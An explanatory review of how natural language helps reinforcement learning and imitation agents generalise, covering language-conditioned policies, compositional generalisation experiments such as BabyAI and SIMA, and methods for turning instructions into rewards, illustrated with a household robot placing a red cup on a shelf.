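# Natural language as an interface for generalisation and transfer in reinforcement learning agents

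## What does it mean to give a learning agent language?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a game-playing program or the software that controls a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to outcomes. These agents can become very good at one task, but they tend to do badly when the task or its surroundings change, and then need retraining. Researchers have tried natural language as one remedy. People use it to give each other tasks, describe places the listener has never seen and pass on general knowledge. An agent that could use the same sentences might have less to relearn from reward alone.

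Consider a household robot with one arm and a camera. A red cup, a blue cup and a plate are on the table in front of it, and a shelf hangs on the wall. Someone asks the robot to "put the red cup on the shelf".

### How an agent learns from reward

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) writes as ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. S is the set of states, and for the robot a state is a complete arrangement of arm, cups, plate and shelf. A is the set of actions, for example small movements of the gripper. T gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another, so it can account for a cup slipping. R is the reward function, which here might give 1 when the red cup comes to rest on the shelf and 0 at every other step. "Markov" means that the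 current state contains everything about the past that affects what happens next.

A policy, written π(a|s), is the rule by which the agent picks an action. It gives the probability of action a in state s, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the tenth step adds 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, to the return, so a robot scores higher if it finishes the task sooner. A real robot never has the full state, so its policy works from an observation, o, made up of camera images and joint readings.

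A policy π(a|s) chooses actions based on the state. Only the reward function R specifies the task, and the policy does not receive R as an input. After training, the network can do only the task it was rewarded for. If that task was putting a red cup on a shelf, getting the agent to move the blue cup instead requires a new reward function and another round of training.

Even on its one task, the agent may have learned something other than what the designer intended. In the Atari game Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its position is a good guide to the ball's height, and trained agents rely on it. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered a range of Atari games to look for more shortcuts like this. In their version of Pong, the opponent's paddle stays still while the ball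 flies towards the agent. Most of their changes make a game easier for a person, or at least no harder, but every type of agent they tested lost a significant part of its score across 17 games. One type, IMPALA, still averaged above expert human level, but ordinary people with 10 to 15 minutes of practice adapted far better.

Such failures are easy to miss because the most common benchmarks test an agent on exactly the environment it trained on. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang et al., 2021) criticises this practice and offers a framework for better tests, the contextual Markov decision process. A variable c, the context, fixes the game level, the room or the goal for an episode. The agent trains on one set of contexts and is tested on another with no further training, which is what "zero-shot" means. The generalisation gap is the average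 return on the training contexts minus the average return on the test contexts. A small gap alone is weak evidence of generalisation, since a policy that acts at random will usually have a gap near zero. In this framework, a sentence is an easy way to give the policy information about c.

### From a fixed goal to a sentence

To make one policy serve many tasks, researchers give it the goal as a second input. The policy becomes π(a|s,g) and the reward becomes R(s,a,g), where g is the goal. Training then maximises the return averaged over many goals (Jiang, Gu and colleagues, 2019, *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*). When g is a sentence, the policy is called language-conditioned.

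A goal can also be given as a photograph of the finished scene or a set of coordinates. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026) observe in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* that most benchmarks for goal-conditioned agents use target states of this sort. For such goals, the textbook reward is 1 if the state s equals the goal g and 0 otherwise (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). A photograph of the tidy kitchen specifies where on the shelf the cup stands and which way its handle points. It also specifies where the blue cup and the plate should be, whether or not their positions matter.

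A sentence that describes a goal is satisfied by any state in a region S_g of the state space S, in the notation of *Grounding Hindsight Instructions in Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2022). This region can consist of several pieces that lie far apart. Jiang and colleagues give the example "red ball in front of blue cube", which fits many scenes that look very different. One state can also satisfy many sentences. If a robot moves the red cup from the table to the shelf, the final state satisfies both "put the red cup on the shelf" and "take the red cup off the table".

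Jiang and colleagues represent a goal as a region of states, using a function Ψ(s,g) that returns 1 if state s satisfies instruction g and 0 otherwise. A single target state is a special case in which Ψ checks whether s is close enough to the target.

The extra freedom makes training harder. We can measure how far a robot is from a target position and give it partial credit for getting closer. Nobody has an equally good measure of how far a scene is from a sentence, so an agent trained on Ψ alone gets no reward until it succeeds. The extra freedom also reduces precision. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2020) contrasts agents trained on target states, which cannot take abstract instructions, with agents trained on abstract instructions, which do not learn to reach exact positions. Coordinates may work better than words if, for example, the cup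 has to stand on a particular coaster.

A region of end states also cannot capture every request, since a word like "slowly" describes how the robot should move, not where things should end up. *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (Gao, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) covers such cases by defining a task as a distribution of starting states, an instruction, and a success function that judges the whole sequence of states and actions. The instruction and the success function are separate, so they can conflict. Read literally, "put the red cup on the shelf" allows the robot to leave the cup on its side, and to sweep the blue cup onto the floor on the way. The speaker would object to both, but whether they lower the robot's score depends on the success function, which the researcher writes and the robot cannot see.

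To use the sentence, the agent must have learned to link "red", "cup", "shelf" and "put" to the colours, objects, places and movements they refer to. This link is called grounding, and feeding a sentence into a network does not guarantee it. If the right action in every training episode with this table was to put the red cup on the shelf, a policy could score perfectly while ignoring the words. The failure would become visible only when someone gave a different instruction, such as one asking for the blue cup.

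### Language as the task and language as help

Instructions are only one kind of language a person might give a robot. Luketina and colleagues divide the field into language-conditional reinforcement learning, where language is part of the problem itself, and language-assisted reinforcement learning, where the agent could solve the problem without language but text may speed up learning or help with transfer. Removing the text shows which setting applies. If a robot is told to "put the red cup on the shelf", it has no way to know which cup to move once that instruction is removed. If the removed text is instead a note that reads "the left end of the shelf is loose", the task stays the same and the robot can still learn about the shelf by trial and error.

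They also ask what the text is about. Task-dependent text concerns the problem at hand, and task-independent text is general. Their illustrations come from a video game with ladders, ropes and skulls:

- Language-conditional text tells the player to go down the ladder, walk right at once and jump to the yellow rope.
- Language-assisted, task-dependent text explains that some skulls roll and some bounce, and that the player must jump over the rolling ones and walk under the bouncing ones.
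- Task-independent text comes from sources that have nothing to do with the game. Sentences in which keys open locks can shape an agent's representation of the word "key" before it has played at all.

For the household robot, the general text might be the millions of web pages that describe cups holding drinks and therefore standing upright. None of them is about this kitchen, but they could help the robot infer what the speaker left out of the request.

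The two settings can overlap. A list of steps can be both an instruction and an aid, since it often helps an agent structure its behaviour even when the reward alone would define the task. Some environments are also made of text. *An Overview of Natural Language State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2020) reviews text-based games, where a written passage describes the agent's situation, and dialogue systems, where the conversation is part of the state. Both count as language-conditional because the task would not exist without the language.

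### Demonstrations and pre-trained models

Much of the recent evidence on language and robots comes from agents trained by imitation learning, without reward. A person performs the task, often by steering the robot remotely, and the policy learns to reproduce the recorded actions. *RL²-VLA* (2026) formulates this as maximising the average of log π(a|o,ℓ) over triples of an observation o, an action a and an instruction ℓ, which makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible.

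Work on imitation belongs in an account of reinforcement learning because both methods can produce a policy that takes an observation and a sentence and returns an action, and both kinds of policy can be tested on new requests. Luketina and colleagues include imitation for a similar reason, as they hold that their arguments apply to sequential decision-making in general. The training signals differ, though, because a demonstration shows what one person did without marking which features of the scene or the sentence made it right. A result from imitation is therefore good evidence about language-conditioned policies but weaker evidence about learning from reward.

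Most of these robots now start from a vision-language model (VLM), a network pre-trained on images and text that answers in text. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM trained further, mostly on demonstrations, to output robot actions. The first VLA was Google's RT-2, in 2023. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) recounts how RT-2 moved a Coke can to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who appeared nowhere in the robot data. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes supervised fine-tuning on the target robot as still the default and reinforcement learning from the robot's own attempts as a recent addition.

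In a robot-use agent, a general reasoning model operates the robot directly, without the specialised robot model, much as it might operate a computer. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, compares the model to a puppeteer. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, tested the idea on robots including a simulated humanoid and a real four-legged robot. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, describe a version in which the model looks at the camera images, reasons in words and writes out the gripper's next position. Ordinary control software turns that position into joint movements, and then the model looks again. They trained the model by reinforcement learning in simulation, with the same reward function as at the start of the cup example, 1 for a completed task and 0 otherwise.

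### Five kinds of generalisation

Saying that an agent generalises can mean several things. Gao and colleagues sort changes to a task by whether they affect the robot's initial view, the wording of the instruction, the behaviour an expert would show, or any combination of these. Rewording a request changes only the instruction, while asking for the blue cup instead also changes the right behaviour. Kirk and colleagues add compositional generalisation, which is defined relative to the training data as the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Together, these schemes give five kinds of test.

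| Kind | What is new | Example with the red cup |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Only the phrasing | "Set the red cup up on the shelf" |
| New combination | The pairing of familiar words and concepts | Training included red plates and blue cups, but no red cup |
| New task in a known scene | The goal, in the same kitchen | "Put the red cup on the plate" |
| New environment | The room, its objects or how they behave | Another kitchen, with a higher shelf |
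| New robot body | The arm or the gripper | A robot with two arms |

These kinds of generalisation can overlap. "Put the red cup on the plate" is a new task in a known scene, and it may also be a new combination. Pre-training makes the kinds harder to tell apart. When researchers call a vision-language-action (VLA) model's result zero-shot, they usually mean that the model had no robot demonstrations of the task, but its web training data may still have contained many examples of cups on shelves.

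Averaging the different kinds of change into one score can hide large differences between them. Tang and colleagues cite results for π0.5, a widely used VLA, on a set of simulated tabletop tasks that were changed in four ways. The testers gave the robot a new task in a familiar scene, swapped the positions of objects, reworded the request or altered how the objects looked. The robot's average success rate was 53.3%, but it was only 0.75% on new tasks in a familiar scene.

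Skill with one change in wording also doesn't predict skill with another. A robot that understands "set the red cup up on the shelf" may not understand a request for "the red thing". Gao and colleagues compared robot models and found that those that coped with one purely visual change tended to cope with others, with an average correlation of 0.84. For changes that affected only the instruction, such as a rephrased request or a reference to an object by its colour, the average correlation was −0.07. They compared only a handful of models, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

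## How does an agent learn to follow instructions it has never seen?

A language-conditioned policy outputs an action for any sentence, including one that was not in its training data. A robot that has practised with red plates and blue cups, but never red cups, will still move its arm when told to "put the red cup on the shelf". Whether the arm moves towards the red cup depends on how the network combines words with images, and on what it had to learn about each word during training.

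### From sentence to action

An early agent from the AI company DeepMind, which Hermann, Hill and colleagues (2017), in *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World*, describe, goes through steps that most later agents share:

1. Encode the sentence. Each word becomes a list of 128 numbers, a vector, which training adjusts. The simplest encoder adds the vectors together. This loses the word order, so "put the cup on the plate" and "put the plate on the cup" come out identical. Where order mattered, the researchers used a recurrent network, which takes in one word at a time and updates a running summary.
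2. Encode the observation. A convolutional network turns the camera image into 64 feature maps, each a 7 × 7 grid that records where some visual pattern appears. That makes 3,136 numbers.
3. Fuse the two encodings.
4. Choose an action. Another recurrent network carries information over from earlier steps, and a final layer gives every action a score. A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.
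5. Train all the parts together, either by making rewarded actions more probable or by making demonstrated actions more probable.

Designs differ most at the third step. Hermann and colleagues used concatenation, which joins the 3,136 numbers representing the image and the 128 representing the sentence into one list of 3,264. Later layers then have to learn that "red" refers to colour and "cup" to shape.

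Gated attention gives the sentence a more direct effect on the image. The network uses the sentence to compute a multiplier for each feature map, so the word "red" can strengthen a map that responds to red things and weaken the others. A related method, FiLM, also adds an offset, replacing feature map F_c with γ_c(ℓ)F_c + β_c(ℓ), where the multiplier γ_c and the offset β_c depend on the sentence ℓ. *BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) uses FiLM and points out that gated attention is the same operation without the offsets, applied only at the output layer.

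In cross-attention, the network compares a query vector with a set of other vectors, such as those for words or image regions. It gives each of those vectors a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and passes on the weighted average. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) used cross-attention to draw on the image, the instruction and a memory of earlier steps together.

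### New pairs of familiar words

Hermann and colleagues put their agent in a simulated room with two objects and gave it a one-word instruction, such as a shape or a colour. Choosing the right object earned a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1. From reward alone, the agent learned nothing in millions of episodes. It received only one reward in an episode of up to 300 steps, so it got very little feedback on what it saw along the way. The researchers then added tasks that gave constant feedback, including predicting the next image from the current image and action, and predicting the instruction word from the current view. With these additions the agent could learn from a vocabulary of 59 words, and it learned new words faster the more it already knew.

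They next trained the agent on single words and about 90% of the possible colour-and-shape phrases, and tested it on the remaining phrases. It could interpret a new phrase if it knew both words. This worked even when the agent trained only on two-word phrases, so it had to work out what "blue" contributes to "blue ladder".

A later experiment of the same kind has rounder numbers. Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019), in *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, used ten colours and ten shapes, which make 100 pairs. They singled out two colours, red and green, and two shapes, the hat and the ice lolly. Training covered these pairs:

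- the other 8 colours with the other 8 shapes, 64 pairs
- red and green with the other 8 shapes, 16 pairs
- the other 8 colours with the hat and the ice lolly, 16 pairs

That leaves four of the 100 pairs for the test: the red hat, the green hat, the red ice lolly and the green ice lolly. The agents had seen red balls and blue hats, but never a red hat. In the test they chose between two objects, and the wrong one could share its colour or shape with the right one, so neither word was enough alone. The agents averaged 97% success, compared with 50% for guessing.

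An agent that had memorised whole phrases could not have done this. But the test was fairly easy, since training covered 96% of the pairs and included every test word in eight different pairs.

### Building in analogies

Reward alone does not require a network to represent "pick up" in the same way for every object. In *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Singh and colleagues (2017) made this consistency an explicit part of training. Their agent acted in a world built in Minecraft, and its tasks were pairs such as [Pick up, Pig]. The network that carried out the tasks received each pair as a code, chosen by a separate controller that took in the written instructions.

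The network assigns each task g a point φ(g) in an abstract space. Oh and colleagues added a penalty unless analogous tasks formed a parallelogram:

φ(visit, X) − φ(visit, Y) ≈ φ(pick up, X) − φ(pick up, Y)

Suppose "visit pig" is at (1, 0), "visit sheep" at (1, 3) and "pick up pig" at (4, 0). The constraint then places "pick up sheep" at (4, 3), even if the agent has never practised it. Two further penalties keep different tasks apart, because the network could otherwise satisfy the equation by putting every task at the same point.

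The agent succeeded on 99.8% of practised tasks with or without the constraint. On new combinations of action and object, the constraint raised success from 34.8% to 99.5%. In another test, the agent had to repeat a task a given number of times. After it practised with 1, 3 and 5 repetitions, it was tested on 2, 4, 6 and 7, where the constraint raised success from 24.9% to 94.5%.

The largest gain, from 2.2% to 99.7%, came on the instruction "interact with", which meant picking up some objects and transforming others. The agent had to do this with objects it had never practised the instruction on. However, Oh and colleagues applied the analogies only within each group of objects, so training included information about which group a new object belonged to. The method works well when the designer already knows which tasks are analogous, but a person typing a request to a robot doesn't provide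 that information.

### What a simple instruction costs

Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues measured how much training an agent needs to follow instructions at all. Their platform, BabyAI, is a two-dimensional grid of rooms with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors. Its instructions come from a small subset of English that still allows 2.48 × 10¹⁹ sentences. A hand-written program that can solve every task serves as the teacher and generates as many demonstrations as needed. The researchers counted a level as solved once the agent succeeded on 99% of its tasks.

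| Level | What the agent must do in one room | Demonstrations needed (thousands) | Episodes needed with reward (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | Go to the red ball, ignoring other objects | 50–62 | 261–334 |
| GoToLocal | Go to whichever object the sentence names | 149–193 | 903–1,114 |
| PickupLoc | Pick up an object that the sentence may describe by its location | 204–241 | 1,447–1,643 |
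| PutNextLocal | Put one named object next to another | 245–323 | 2,186–2,727 |

The first two levels differ mainly in whether the agent needs the instruction. In GoToRedBall the target is always the red ball, so the agent can ignore the instruction. In the second level the target depends on the instruction, and the agent needed about three times as much training, whether it learned from demonstrations or from reward.

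The hardest level combines all the skills from the other levels. A single instruction can tell the agent to fetch a box that is behind it, then walk to a key and open a door. A million demonstrations can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible instructions, and an agent trained on that many succeeded 77% of the time. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) reported that three small changes to the network raised this to 90.4% and made learning from reward up to three times as efficient. However, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues had earlier estimated that efficiency would have to improve a thousandfold before training with a human teacher became realistic.

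Practice on an easier level helped if it taught skills the harder level required. Agents that first learned GoToLocal needed only 71,000 to 89,000 demonstrations to learn PickupLoc, about a third of the usual number. Other agents first practised finding the only object in a maze, which they could do without understanding the instruction. They then needed more demonstrations than untrained agents to learn to find a named object in a maze with several objects.

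### Which training conditions help

One response to these problems is to build the structure of language into the network. In a modular network, for example, separate small networks handle parts of an instruction, and the instruction's grammar determines how those networks are connected. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues considered this approach promising. Hill and colleagues instead kept a generic network, which combined words and images by concatenation, and varied the agent's experience.

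Researchers trained an agent in a simulated 3D room to find a range of objects and to lift some of them. When they asked it to lift a dozen objects that it had only practised finding, it did so almost perfectly. In a similar test, it put objects on a bed or a tray with over 90% accuracy, although it had only practised lifting those objects. The researchers then investigated which conditions led to such results.

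Training on more words helped the agent apply "not" to new objects. Hill and colleagues taught the agent instructions such as "find a box" and "find [something that is] not a box", then tested "not" with objects for which it had only learned the positive form. With six objects in the negation training, accuracy was 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the agent tended to go to the object it should have avoided. Accuracy rose to 60% with 40 objects and 78% with 100, a clear improvement but still a poor grasp of "not".

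The agent's viewpoint also affected how well it generalised. In a grid world seen from above through a fixed view, agents that had practised putting three objects on a bed could do the same with seven other objects 40% of the time. When the view moved to keep the agent at the centre of the image, they succeeded 60% of the time, close to the 63% for agents in a 3D room. Agents whose moving view still took in the whole room succeeded 64% of the time, so the improvement didn't depend on the moving view hiding part of the room.

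Moving around also gave the agent many views of each object. Hill and colleagues used the same colour-and-shape instructions to train an agent that could walk about and a network that picked out the right object from a single still image. On new combinations of colour and shape, the agent reached 100% accuracy and the network 80%.

Hill and colleagues also tested whether language itself was responsible for this generalisation. Agents in a grid world had to collect all the objects of one kind, such as red squares. Some agents received the name of the kind, while others had to work it out from their first reward. After the researchers discounted episodes that began with a wrong guess, the agents without words did slightly worse on new combinations of colour and shape, but the gap became negligible with more training. The researchers do not regard this result as conclusive, but it suggests that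 varied experience can teach agents to recombine colours and shapes, with or without words for them.

### Labels for unstructured play

Collecting varied experience takes a lot of work if someone has to stage and label a demonstration of every task. Lynch and Sermanet (2020), in *Language Conditioned Imitation Learning over Unstructured Data*, found a way to use unlabelled recordings. People steered a simulated robot arm for about seven hours, playing with the objects on a desk, including a drawer, a sliding door, a block and some buttons. The researchers cut the recording into about 10 million overlapping windows of one to two seconds.

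Each window demonstrates how to reach its own last frame, so that frame can serve as a goal image without annotation. For 10,000 of the windows, annotators also watched the clip and wrote an instruction that would have produced it, a form of hindsight relabelling. One encoder maps goal images to a vector z, another maps sentences into the same space, and a single policy π(a|s,z) learns from both. The policy learns most of its motor control from the images and needs the sentences mainly to link words to goals it can already reach.

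Labels covered only 0.1% of the windows, but annotation took more work than that percentage suggests, because 10,000 clips of this length amount to roughly three to five and a half hours of video. Not having to plan, perform and separate demonstrations of particular tasks saved more effort than labelling so few windows.

The policy trained on play data followed 68.6% of written instructions across 18 tasks, compared with 20.0% for a policy trained on 100 labelled demonstrations of each task. Part of the gap came from the amount of data, but the success rate was still 47.1% when the play data was reduced to the same size as the demonstration data. Written instructions worked about as well as goal images, which gave a success rate of 66.4%.

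Of the sentences in this test, 74.3% had also occurred in the training data. On about 15,000 instructions reworded with unfamiliar synonyms, success dropped to 37.6%, or to 60.2% with a sentence encoder pre-trained on general text.

### Games held out of training

Abi Raad and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the same general approach across whole games. Their agent, SIMA, sees the screen and a typed instruction, and responds with keyboard and mouse actions. It learned by imitating people in more than ten commercial video games and research environments, mostly on tasks that take under ten seconds.

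While SIMA runs, a technique called classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the words. The network scores the actions twice, with and without the instruction, and exaggerates the difference:

score = π(image, language) + λ[π(image, language) − π(image, ·)]

If the instruction raises an action's score from 1 to 2, setting λ to 1 raises it further to 3. In three research environments, the agent followed instructions noticeably worse without this step.

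To test transfer, the team trained separate agents, each on all but one environment, and then tested each agent in the environment it had missed, without further training. These agents almost always did better than an agent that received no language. They could follow general instructions such as "go down the hill" and grab objects by colour, which was easier because most games use the left mouse button for grabbing.

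In most cases the agent's vision networks had already seen images from the held-out game. The exception was Goat Simulator 3, in which the player is a goat that causes havoc. On that game, the agent trained only on other games performed about as well as a specialist trained only on Goat Simulator 3. The specialist was better at interactions peculiar to the game, while the other agent was better at skills common to many games. The specialist also had relatively little data to learn from, so it was a fairly weak baseline.

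Even in a game it had trained on, SIMA succeeded much less often than experienced players. It completed 34% of a set of tasks in No Man's Sky, a space exploration game. Experienced players completed 60% under the same strict judges, and an agent without language completed 11%.

### Matching text to recorded behaviour

Imitation needs good demonstrations, but recordings of mediocre behaviour are often easier to get. Offline meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent on recorded actions and rewards from many tasks so that it can take on related ones. The agent usually has to see examples of a new task or explore it first to find out what earns reward. *Text-to-Decision Agent* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces this step with a written description of the task.

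The first step is to train an encoder that compresses a recording into a vector. A second network uses the vector to predict rewards and next states in a different recording of the same task, so the vector has to capture what is particular to the task. The next step is to adjust a pre-trained text encoder so that it maps each description close to the vector for its own task. With four recordings and four descriptions, there are 16 possible pairings, and training moves the 4 correct pairs closer together and the 12 wrong ones further apart. Finally, a policy learns to act from the state and the adjusted text vector.

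On new tasks, the better of the two versions outscored two earlier language-conditioned methods on all four benchmarks. In Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, it earned an average return of 1,376, against 1,188 for the better of the earlier methods. When a simulated four-legged "ant" had to run in a given direction, one version scored 970, but the other scored 571, below both earlier methods (700 and 787).

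The researchers removed parts of the better ant agent to see where its score came from. The complete agent scored 963 in this test, compared with 792 for a version that skipped the matching step and left the text encoder unchanged. Without text, the agent scored 243 because it could not know which direction to run. Matching therefore produced a moderate gain beyond what the words alone provided. The ant's new tasks were new directions on the same circle, which is probably an easier kind of generalisation than combining words in a new way.

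### Longer instructions and new movements

Success still falls as instructions get longer. Oh and colleagues trained their agent on lists of four instructions and tested it on lists of 20. It completed the whole list 75% of the time when the individual instructions were familiar and 56% when they were not. The policy that learned from play succeeded on 68.6% of single instructions but only 52.1% of chains of four. *SIMA 2* (2025) describes SIMA's successor, which can reason about its tasks but still has trouble with very long ones.

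Agents have more difficulty with new movements than with new sentences. When Hill and colleagues' agent first lifted a helicopter, it could use the same motion it used for a pencil, because lifting in that simulation did not depend on an object's shape. Lynch and Sermanet tested new wordings, but only for kinds of manipulation that the robot had already practised. The agents that entered a game for the first time could walk downhill but fell short on skills specific to that game.

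## How can words be turned into a reward?

A robot learning to put the red cup on the shelf by reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. In a simulated world such as BabyAI, a program can compute the score by checking every object's position against the instruction, but in a real kitchen the program isn't given those positions. Even in simulation, a programmer has to decide what each instruction means, for example whether a block in the top right corner of a grid is "above" one in the bottom left. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get the success function Ψ(s,g) from the words themselves.

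### Learning to recognise success

A network can learn what success looks like from examples of finished tasks. In *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) trained a policy together with a reward model, a learned function that scores how well a state or behaviour satisfies a goal. Their reward model is a discriminator that outputs D(c,s), the probability that state s satisfies instruction c. The policy receives a reward of 1 whenever that probability is above 0.5.

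The discriminator's positive examples are instructions paired with states that satisfy them. Its negative examples are the states that the policy visits while it attempts an instruction. Early in training, the policy nearly always fails, so labelling all of these states as failures is almost correct. As the policy improves, more of the states it visits are successes mislabelled as failures (false negatives). The discriminator then learns to reject correct states, and the policy gets worse.

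The remedy is to discard the visited states with the highest D scores, since they are the most likely to be successes. Discarding 75% worked best, which left the 25 lowest-scoring states out of 100 as negative examples. Discarding fewer made the agent learn faster at first, but its performance started to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps.

In a grid world with 990 instructions, such as one to put a red circle directly above a blue square, the agent trained with this method succeeded 99.5% of the time, close to the 99.9% of the best agent trained with a hand-written reward. In a separate test, it did equally well on instructions held out of training. But the method needed many examples of finished tasks. The agent reached 60% with 8,000 examples, and the best results took more than 100,000.

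In another set of tasks, the agent had to arrange blocks into shapes. The researchers never wrote a reward function for these tasks and checked the results by eye. The agent built the right shape 92% of the time with four blocks, but only 24% of the time when four blocks of another colour were in the way.

A separate reward model is also useful when the environment changes. After training, Bahdanau and colleagues made all red squares immovable, and success on instructions that mentioned a red square fell from 98% to 52%. The meaning of the instructions had not changed, so the researchers kept the reward model fixed and used it to train the policy further. Success rose to 69.3% without any new examples.

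### Rewards that carry over to a new house

Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019), in *From Language to Goals*, tested this idea across whole houses. The route to the fruit bowl differs from house to house, but fruit bowls look much alike. A reward function therefore only has to identify the fruit bowl, and the agent can then find its own way there, whereas a policy copied from demonstrations has to produce the right route in an unfamiliar house.

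They learned the reward function by inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from demonstrations to a reward that would explain them. It assumes that people are more likely to follow a path τ if its total reward is higher:

p(τ) ∝ exp(r(τ))

At each training step, the algorithm computes the best policy for the current reward and compares its behaviour with the demonstrations. It then raises the reward for states and actions that are more common in the demonstrations and lowers it for those more common under the computed policy. For example, if the demonstrators always end up at the fruit bowl but the computed policy leads to the bathroom, the algorithm raises the reward for the fruit bowl and lowers it for the bathroom.

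In simulated houses that were not in the training data, an agent using the learned reward completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 8.5% for a copied policy. This comparison favoured the learned reward, because a planner with a complete model of each new house worked out the agent's route. When the agent had to learn by trial and error with DQN, a standard algorithm, it completed only 8.0% of tasks. Much of that drop came from exploration, since an agent moving at random almost never reached the goal. Even with a reward network trained on the true rewards, DQN completed only 9.2%.

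The copied policy was also worse in the training houses, at 40.3% against 66.9%, so poor transfer doesn't explain the whole gap. The learned reward function often mistakenly rewarded the agent for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down. In a follow-up, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, Zhou and Small (2020) learned the reward and the policy together and generated extra goals to relabel the agent's paths. Their method beat several others by a large margin on a set of navigation instructions.

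### Rewarding progress

When an agent rarely reaches its goal, rewarding progress along the way can help. This is called reward shaping, and an expert normally has to design the rewards. In *Using Natural Language for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Niekum and Mooney (2019) instead based these rewards on written instructions. Their agent played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with instructions such as "Jump over the skull while going to the left".

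They trained a network on 6,870 descriptions that people had written for three-second clips of the game. The network estimates whether the agent's actions so far match the instruction. It never sees the screen, only how often the agent has taken each action, so for this instruction it looks for a lot of jumping and moving left. If φ is the probability of a match minus the probability of a mismatch, the extra reward at step t is:

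γφ_t − φ_(t−1)

An agent that raises φ from 0.2 to 0.6 earns about 0.4 when γ is close to 1, and loses about 0.4 if φ falls back to 0.2. Going back and forth therefore earns almost nothing. Goyal and colleagues prove that a policy that was best under the original reward is still best after the extra reward is added.

Across 15 tasks, agents with the extra reward completed an average of 1,529 episodes in 500,000 steps, 69% more than the 903 completed without it. They learned significantly faster on 11 of the tasks and significantly slower on one. More recent methods address the same shortage of feedback by using language models to reward exploration.

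### Comparing an image with a sentence

All of these methods need examples from the agent's own environment. A vision-language model has already learned from a huge number of captioned images, so it may be able to score a new task without them. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with CLIP, an earlier kind of VLM that outputs vectors instead of text. CLIP turns an image into a vector x and a sentence into a vector g, and its training brings matching images and sentences close together. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

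R = (g · x) / (‖g‖ ‖x‖)

It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The image vector also reflects things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the background. To reduce their influence, the researchers added a baseline sentence that describes the scene without the goal. For the goal "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline was "a humanoid robot". Let b be the baseline's vector, scale all three vectors to length 1, and draw a line L through b and g. The corrected reward is:

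R = 1 − ½‖α proj_L(x) + (1 − α)x − g‖²

Here proj_L(x) is the point closest to x on the line from baseline to goal. With α = 0, the formula reduces to the plain cosine, because ‖x − g‖² = 2 − 2(g · x) for vectors of length 1. With α = 1, only the image's position along the line counts. Values in between usually worked best.

The main experiment used the plain cosine to train a simulated humanoid. The humanoid learned five of eight poses, including kneeling, the lotus position and the splits, with a 100% success rate. It reached 64% for hands on hips and 0% for crossed arms and standing on one leg. One of the researchers judged the videos and counted an episode as a success if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time. The researchers suspect that CLIP could not reliably distinguish crossed arms from ordinary standing. In separate tests, the baseline correction brought the rewards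 for kneeling closer to human labels.

The quality of the reward depended heavily on the model and on how realistic the images were. Of four CLIP models, only the largest produced a reward that trained the humanoid to kneel, and the others had a 0% success rate. With the simulator's original colours and camera, the largest model reached only 36%. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%.

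### Rewards written as code

A language model can also write the reward function as a program, which people can read and correct. In *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023) built rewards from simple terms that each measure how far the robot is from some target:

R = −Σ wᵢ nᵢ(rᵢ)

Each rᵢ is an error, such as the robot's current body height minus the desired height. The function nᵢ turns the error into a penalty that is smallest when the error is zero, and the weight wᵢ sets how much it matters. A reward of this form for the household robot could look like this:

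```
def reward(cup_position, cup_tilt, shelf_position):
    distance = norm(cup_position - shelf_position)
    return -1.0 * distance - 0.5 * cup_tilt
```

Suppose the tilt is 0 for an upright cup and 1 for a cup on its side. A red cup standing 0.8 metres from its place on the shelf scores −0.8, and the score rises steadily as the robot brings it closer. The cup scores 0 once it stands on the shelf but −0.5 if it lies there on its side. The function therefore favours an upright cup, although the speaker didn't mention this preference. It doesn't penalise knocking the blue cup onto the floor, which the speaker also didn't mention but would want the robot to avoid. Working out such unstated preferences from what a person says is a separate problem.

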